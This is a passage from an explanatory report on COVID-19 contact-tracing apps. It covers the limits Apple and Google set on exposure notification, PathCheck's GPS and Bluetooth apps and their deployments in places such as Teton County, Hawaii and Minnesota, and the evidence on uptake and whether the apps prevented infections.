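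Ray also counts France among the governments that the companies forced to abandon their plans, but France launched StopCovid with ROBERT and a central server. In *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems*, Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022) still described ROBERT and the Apple–Google system as the two most widely deployed. So a government could refuse the companies' terms if it accepted an app that worked less well on iPhones.

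### PathCheck's response

The Safe Paths team had welcomed the April announcement and planned to add the new Bluetooth function to its GPS app. It also argued in *Holistic Solution beyond Bluetooth* that Bluetooth raised more privacy concerns than GPS for healthy people. A phone receives GPS signals without sending anything, whereas a Bluetooth app broadcasts a code every few seconds. A company with an app on hundreds of millions of phones could change it to detect these codes. Raskar told Ananthaswamy in *What do Public Health Authorities need for COVID-19?* that businesses would "definitely" exploit the signals.

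Raskar was right that broadcasting creates a risk that GPS does not. But the codes are random and change every 10 to 15 minutes, so a listener cannot follow a healthy person for long without the key. Anyone who gets into a phone with a GPS log can see weeks of its owner's movements. For most healthy users, the log is probably more sensitive than the codes.

The team also argued that low uptake would limit Bluetooth more than GPS. If 12% of people have a Bluetooth app, both people will have it in only 1.44% of encounters (0.12 × 0.12), whereas a GPS app with the same uptake could identify 12% of the places that infected people had visited. These figures measure different things, because the GPS figure assumes that everyone else hears about the places from the local news rather than from an automatic alert.

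The team had a better case on context. An Apple–Google alert gave the day of the exposure but not the time or place. Alice could not tell whether it came from the train, where she wore a mask, or from a neighbor's phone on the other side of a wall. Raskar, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adding Location and Global Context to the Google/Apple Exposure Notification Bluetooth API*, suggested several ways to tell her. In the one they recommended, Bob's phone would encrypt its GPS position with its key for the day and broadcast the result along with the usual code. Alice's phone would store it without being able to read it. If Bob later tested positive and uploaded his key, her phone could decrypt the position and show her where they had met, without revealing the rest of his movements.

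In a variant, Bob's phone would add a second secret to the encryption key. If he withheld that secret after his diagnosis, Alice would still get the alert but not the location. The phone could also blur the location by a few hundred meters in a city and up to a kilometer elsewhere.

The cryptographic scheme required a change to what phones broadcast, which only Apple and Google could have made. Raskar and colleagues thought the message had "plenty of space", although it already filled the 31 bytes of a standard Bluetooth broadcast. They also proposed a much simpler method, in which Alice's phone would keep its own blurred location log and look up the entry for the time of the contact. This needed no new broadcast, but the ban on location data ruled it out.

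Either version would have made Bob easier to identify, a risk that PathCheck also acknowledged for its GPS alerts. The DP-3T team had limited its records to the day, after epidemiologists advised that this was precise enough.

PathCheck gave in to the rules but kept GPS. In May it announced Project Aurora, an open-source Bluetooth app and server for health authorities, which it kept separate from Safe Paths and Safe Places. An authority that wanted both Bluetooth and GPS had to keep the data apart and persuade people to install two apps. By August the foundation was working with Apple and Google "on a daily basis", Jakimowicz said in *Responsible AI webinar, 20th August*.

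### Did the rules shut out something better?

Ray argued that they did. Steve Penrod of TripleBlind told Ray that the April announcement alone had slowed or stopped Safe Paths rollouts in several communities. The May rules then ended most attempts to combine Bluetooth with other information. Health departments lost a tool that could have jogged patients' memories, shown which places needed disinfecting and revealed which groups the disease was affecting most. In Ray's view, they gained little in return, given what manual tracers already ask.

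The limit of one app per jurisdiction also prevented small trials, such as the one ShareTrace's developers had hoped to run in a single Ohio suburb. ShareTrace, a rival app, was to combine the companies' Bluetooth function with location and self-reported symptoms. Ray discloses having worked on it, and concedes that nobody knows how well any of the alternatives would have worked.

There were still good reasons to start with Bluetooth. Raskar put the accuracy of GPS at 10 to 20 meters, which is too coarse to distinguish two people at one table from two people in neighboring shops. Bluetooth also works underground and inside buildings. It makes errors too, because the signal passes through walls and a body or a bag can weaken it, but it measures something close to the distance that matters. An app that never records location also cannot leak it. Troncoso and colleagues pointed out that European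 law requires a system to use no more personal data than its purpose needs, and finding close contacts does not require location data.

These points justify leaving location out of the standard system, but not forbidding users from keeping a private note of where an exposure happened. Ray's criticism of that ban is convincing. Britain partly worked around it. Its later app, built on the Apple–Google system, asked for the first part of the user's postcode and let people scan QR codes at venue entrances, which the phone stored for 21 days. Ray called this a far more cumbersome way to do what Safe Paths had proposed. But it let users decide at each venue whether to record the visit.

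Apple and Google's best defense is that they were writing rules for the whole world. A location option that is harmless under a careful health department in Ohio could become compulsory under another government, and the companies had no good way to set different rules for trustworthy governments and others.

### Companies as makers of health policy

Even on that defense, two companies were judging what governments could be trusted with. Tamar Sharon, a philosopher of technology, objected to this in *Blind-sided by Privacy?* (2020). Sharon accepted that the system protected privacy well, but argued that the attention to privacy had hidden the way Apple and Google were turning their power over phones into power over public health, where they had no special expertise or democratic mandate. Governments could come to depend on them for basic public services.

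Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital rights at University College London, made a related argument in the Guardian in July 2020. He wrote that keeping data on the phone stops a company from collecting it, but whoever controls the operating system still decides what the phones can do. Privacy law, he argued, does little to limit that power because it deals mainly with personal data. Veale was not against decentralized tracing. He had helped write the DP-3T paper and was the joint statement's press contact for Britain.

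Both objections hold even if Apple and Google chose the better design. The German and British governments answered to voters for their plans, which a parliament could have amended, but no parliament had that power over the companies' rules of 4 May.

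## Which governments used PathCheck's software, and did it reduce infections?

Hawaii, Minnesota, Louisiana, Guam and Cyprus released Bluetooth apps built with PathCheck's software. PathCheck's original app, which used GPS, had one well-documented launch, in Teton County, Wyoming. Studies of similar Bluetooth apps elsewhere found that they prevented infections, so PathCheck's probably prevented some too. But the effect was probably small in most of these places because few people used the apps.

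### What Raskar asked Congress for

On 8 July 2020, Raskar testified to a US House of Representatives task force on artificial intelligence. Apple and Google's system had been available for about two months, but no American state had released an app that used it. Germany and Switzerland had released such apps, and *Statement of Ramesh Raskar* (Raskar, 2020) put uptake there at 15% after less than two weeks.

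Raskar blamed the American delay on the lack of a national strategy for sharing data across state lines. At the time, each state with an app needed its own server, and an app could not warn its user about a patient who used another state's app. His explanation held up fairly well, since the Association of Public Health Laboratories opened a national server that August and many more states launched apps in the fall. Public health experts interviewed by TIME also blamed poor federal coordination, along with states' reluctance to spend limited resources on an unproven tool.

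Raskar had four recommendations for Congress:

- It should promote apps as an addition to manual tracing.
- It should require tracing technology to be open source, and ideally to come from nonprofits.
- It should require solutions that include people without a recent phone. Raskar mentioned QR codes and checking in to a venue by hand.
- It should create a National Pandemic Response Service to coordinate data across state and county lines.

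The second recommendation described PathCheck, which was already building apps for several states and countries. Raskar went further at the hearing than he had in writing, saying that Congress should "require" health authorities to add apps to their manual tracing, according to the transcript, House Committee on Financial Services' *Exposure Notification and Contact Tracing* (2021). Andre Perry of the Brookings Institution told the same hearing that phones were only part of the inclusion problem. He wanted health departments to hire Black and Latino tracers from the neighborhoods they would serve, because the work depends on trust.

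The new service, modeled on the National Weather Service, would monitor cases, predict the spread of a disease and advise on policy. Raskar estimated that it would cost $100 million to $150 million, about 3% to 4% of what Watson and colleagues had requested for 100,000 contact tracers. To avoid a surveillance state, the service would use "a new AI that relies on the information stored in people's smartphones", trained with methods like split learning.

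Raskar did not explain what information the phones would supply. The random Bluetooth codes in the apps that states were about to release are almost useless for predicting where a disease will spread next, so the service would have needed a second app and enough people willing to install it. That August, when PathCheck Foundation (2020) announced Bluetooth projects in seven jurisdictions, Raskar still described split learning as the long-term vision, although the apps in those projects did not need it.

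The task force's chairman, Bill Foster, asked about someone who meets only one other person all week and then gets an alert. Raskar replied that public health required confidentiality more than anonymity, since people eventually have to see a doctor. But unlike a doctor, an acquaintance who guesses the diagnosis has no duty to keep it secret.

### How accurate was the GPS app?

PathCheck's own testers found serious problems with the app in spring 2020. They simulated how it would perform with the location errors and gaps recorded on real Android phones in late April. In the simulation, the app detected a 20-minute coffee meeting between two people only 43% of the time, and it falsely matched two people who stayed 150 meters apart all day on 58% of days.

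| Simulated situation | As recorded | Gaps fixed | Errors fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute coffee meeting detected | 43% | 100% | 43% | 100% |
| 20-minute bus ride together detected | 37% | 98% | 43% | 100% |
| False match, 150 meters apart for a day | 58% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

Fixing only the gaps in recording would have made false alarms much more common, because the gaps had prevented many of them.

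Requiring four of six points to match removed most of the false alarms, since the worst errors were usually single stray points, but it did not address missing points. On 20 May the Android app was recording about 68% of the points it should have, and PathCheck calculated that only 35% of hour-long encounters would lead to an alert.

A new version did much better. In PathCheck Foundation's *1 June*, a tester reported that the app recorded 91% of the expected points and that only 4 of about 730 positions were implausible. The tester judged it good enough for a first release, although battery use had roughly tripled. The test covered one phone for 67 hours, mostly in and around one house in rural Italy, so it could not show how the app would perform in a busy restaurant.

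Haiti was to be one of the first users. In early May 2020, when the country had recorded 85 cases, its health authorities wanted to launch as soon as possible. PathCheck Foundation's *Haiti Field Test* describes a plan to send five or six testers around the country on buses and to meetings, then check which contacts the app found. The planner saw no value in starting until Android positions were accurate to about 20 meters. PathCheck Foundation's App Store listing, *PathCheck SafePlaces*, later included Haiti, Guam, Puerto Rico and Teton County among the places the app served. The listing is weak evidence that the app launched in Haiti, and it doesn't show how many people used it there.

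### Teton County

Teton County, which includes the resort town of Jackson, began looking at Safe Paths in April 2020. The county health officer, Travis Riddell, was "very certain" that it would protect privacy, according to Buckrail's *COVID community update*. The county commissioners were less sure, because the app would record everywhere a person went. A county attorney replied that Apple Maps and Google Maps did too, according to the Torrington Telegram's *Teton County officials explore contact tracing app*. The commissioners voted unanimously to start negotiations, and the app was to be free for the first year.

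Teton County launched the app, by then renamed PathCheck SafePlaces, in late June. Jackson Hole Radio's *Teton County Has Mobile App to Aid in Contact Tracing* (2020) describes two uses for it. Tracers could go through a patient's log to help the patient remember the 48 hours before symptoms began, and other users who had been within thirty feet of the patient could get an alert.

The app could not reliably detect whether two people had been within thirty feet (about 9 meters) of each other. PathCheck's matching used map cells that would be about 28 by 19 meters at Wyoming's latitude, so a user could also get an alert when the patient had been next door. Buckrail reported that the alert gave the day and duration of the contact but not the place. Raskar's team had criticized Apple and Google's alerts for leaving out the context of an exposure, but the team's own GPS app left out most of it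 too. Users could still look through their own log for that day.

Buckrail's *Care19 apps available to assist with COVID exposure and contact tracing* reports that the county later joined the state's program and asked residents to download two other apps. Care19 Diary recorded places where the user spent at least ten minutes, and Care19 Alert used the Apple–Google system. Residents who downloaded both had little reason to keep SafePlaces as well. Care19 Alert launched in August and by late September had twice as many downloads in Wyoming as the older diary, Victor (2020) reported for Wyoming Public Media. Still, KUNM's *Contact tracing apps see mixed success*, which compared states in the region, reported that fewer than 3% of Wyoming's residents had downloaded the state's app.

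When cases surged that fall, Wyoming relied on about 130 public health workers to make calls, and the state stopped trying to notify patients' contacts. Teton County continued notifying contacts with two dozen employees and volunteers, according to High Country News.

### The Bluetooth apps

PathCheck had more success after it accepted Apple and Google's rules. PathCheck Foundation's *Our Impact* lists six exposure notification projects, all of which used Bluetooth. Teton County, Haiti and Puerto Rico are not on the list, although PathCheck had named Puerto Rico in August 2020 as one of the places building an app with its technology.

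| Place | App | Launch or reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | GuideSafe | Pilot in August 2020 for people with a university email address |
| Guam | Guam COVID Alert | Released during the island's second wave |
| Minnesota | COVIDaware MN | November 2020; 556,520 downloads |
| Hawaii | AlohaSafe Alert | Open to everyone from January 2021; one million activations, including visitors |
| Louisiana | COVID Defense | January 2021; about 107,000 users |
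| Cyprus | CovTracer-EN | The government's official app |

PathCheck's role in these projects varied. It developed the Minnesota app with the state, according to MPR News' *Minnesota rolls out new app for COVID exposure alerts* (2020), while the University of Alabama at Birmingham led the work on GuideSafe.

In Puerto Rico, scientific advisers opposed the health department's plan for an Apple–Google app. The Puerto Rico Science and Technology Trust's *COVID-19 contact tracing data collection and management recommendations* stated that such systems had "mostly failed" and recommended a rival called Novid. The advisers cited three news articles, which is weak evidence for rejecting a whole type of system.

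Hawaii also offered AlohaSafe Story, a diary app based on PathCheck's GPS software. It was already available while the Bluetooth app was still in development, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *AlohaSafe app is coming, but Hawaii needs to use it*. The diary app stored 21 days of locations on the phone. If a user tested positive and agreed to share them, a contact tracer issued a six-digit code for the upload, according to the Hawaii Department of Health's *AlohaSafe Story*.

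Hawaii's Bluetooth system had the highest uptake in the country, 45.7% of the population in early May 2021. Arizona had the lowest, at 1.2%. PathCheck can take only part of the credit for Hawaii's figure, because the state was among the first to adopt Exposure Notifications Express, which let iPhone owners turn on alerts in their settings without installing an app, as Maui Now reported. Officials also said the activations included tourists, who couldn't be counted separately because of privacy protections.

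Every state that offered Exposure Notifications Express had higher uptake than any state with only a custom app. Nevada's custom app had reached 5% of adults in several months, and uptake rose to 9% within four days of the switch to Express. In California, 10% of the population turned on notifications within a day. Convenience seems to have mattered more than who wrote the code, although Raskar had expected open source code from a nonprofit to win people's trust. Barry Loudermilk, a Republican member of the task force, had also cited polling in which about two-thirds of Americans distrusted apps from large technology companies or the federal government.

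### How many contacts could the apps cover?

A Bluetooth alert needs the app on both phones, so low uptake limited what these apps could detect. The table shows uptake multiplied by itself, as calculated earlier, for the places that used the apps.

| Uptake | Contacts between two users |
|---|---|
| 2.3% (Louisiana, from PathCheck's user count) | 0.05% |
| 10% (about Minnesota's level, from downloads) | 1% |
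| 40% | 16% |
| 45.7% (Hawaii) | 21% |
| 50% | 25% |

Brian McClendon, a former Google executive who was building a similar app, gave the task force the calculation for 40%. He wanted 60% or 70% uptake and suggested recruiting through employers and universities. Recruiting this way makes sense because people do not mix at random. If everyone in an office has the app, it can cover every contact there even when few other people in the state use it. But the table assumes that all diagnosed users report their result. If only half of them did, the figure for Hawaii would drop from 21% to about 10%.

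Raskar was far more optimistic in his written testimony. Citing MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society, he wrote that 50% adoption of contact tracing could bring the reproduction number down to 0.5 and "eliminate the pandemic", even without social distancing or widespread testing. Watson and colleagues had estimated that each patient infected two or three people on average, so the app would have to prevent between 75% and 83% of infections to reduce that number to 0.5.

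If half the population used the app and people mixed at random, it would detect only a quarter of contacts. Even if every one of those contacts got an alert in time and infected nobody else, the reproduction number would still be at least 1.5, and the outbreak would continue to grow. The model must have included more than alerts between randomly mixing users, such as users who mostly meet each other or patients who isolate themselves. The assumption about testing is also odd, because every alert starts with a positive test. Raskar thought the result was especially important for low-income communities without access to testing, but an app of this kind would have worked worst there.

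Hawaii's launch announcement, as published by the state teachers' union, HSTA, made the more modest claim that 15% uptake, combined with other measures, could reduce infections by 8% and deaths by 6%. At 15% uptake, only 2.25% of contacts are between two users, but small reductions compound. If each infected person passed the virus to 2.25% fewer people, new infections would be almost 9% lower after four rounds of infection. So the claim could be true, but only if nearly all alerts arrive in time and people act on them.

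Publishing patients' GPS trails partly avoids the problem, as Raskar's team had argued, because people without the app can see where a patient has been. This works only for places officials are willing to name.

### Did the apps prevent infections?

The best evidence on whether contact-tracing apps reduced infections comes from places that did not use PathCheck's software. Researchers in Washington State estimated that the state's Apple–Google app prevented about 5,500 cases in its first four months, or 72 per 100,000 residents. In England and Wales, researchers estimated that each percentage-point increase in uptake of the NHS app reduced infections by 2.3%.

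The English and Welsh figure is surprisingly large, because going from 20% to 21% uptake adds only 0.4 percentage points to the share of contacts between two users. Compounding can explain some of the difference, but people who install a tracing app may also be more careful in other ways, and it is hard to separate the two effects completely. Both estimates still point to a real benefit, but they do not apply directly to Minnesota or Louisiana, because under random mixing an app with half the uptake detects only a quarter as many contacts.

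There is much less evidence for claims about PathCheck's own apps. The PathCheck Foundation noted in *PathCheck Partners in the Release AlohaSafe Contact Tracing App* that cases in Hawaii had "gone down considerably" since the launch. But the app then had just over 10,000 downloads from Google's store, and cases rise and fall for many reasons. Hawaiian officials later said, according to Big Island Now, that a preliminary analysis showed the app was effective in notifying people who might otherwise never have heard of their exposure, "thus preventing infections and saving lives". However, notifying people prevents infections only if they then stay away from others.

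Few people in Hawaii sent out alerts. When the system reached one million activations, a little over 600 users had uploaded a code to report an infection, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Official Hawaii COVID-19 notification app reaches 1M activations*. That is about one upload for every 1,600 activations, so the number of activations is a poor measure of how much the system did.

To calculate how many infections an app prevented, a health department would need to know how many people got an alert, how many of them were infected, how many stayed at home because of the alert, and how many people they would otherwise have infected. Because the Apple–Google system did not reveal alerted users' identities to the department, officials could not match them to test results or call them to ask what they did.

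Virginia had about 2 million phones in its system and had sent almost 26,000 alerts by March 2021, but officials could not see where the exposures had happened, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *For States' COVID Contact Tracing Apps, Privacy Tops Utility* (2021). The number of alerts also doesn't show how many infected people the system found. It would have found about 1,300 if one in twenty alerts went to an infected person, but only about 520 if the rate was one in fifty.

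Apple and Google added an analytics system in December 2020 that gave health authorities some totals. A public records request to Minnesota, MuckRock's *COVIDaware MN data*, lists several of them, including the number of alerts, how often users tapped or dismissed them, and how many days passed between exposure and alert. Health authorities could use these figures to see whether alerts came too late to be useful, but not whether anyone had quarantined.

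Exposure notification ended in the United States in May 2023. Apple and Google had said in April 2020 that they would switch it off once the pandemic was over. The Hawaii Department of Health told users on its *AlohaSafe Alert* page that the service would close on 11 May.
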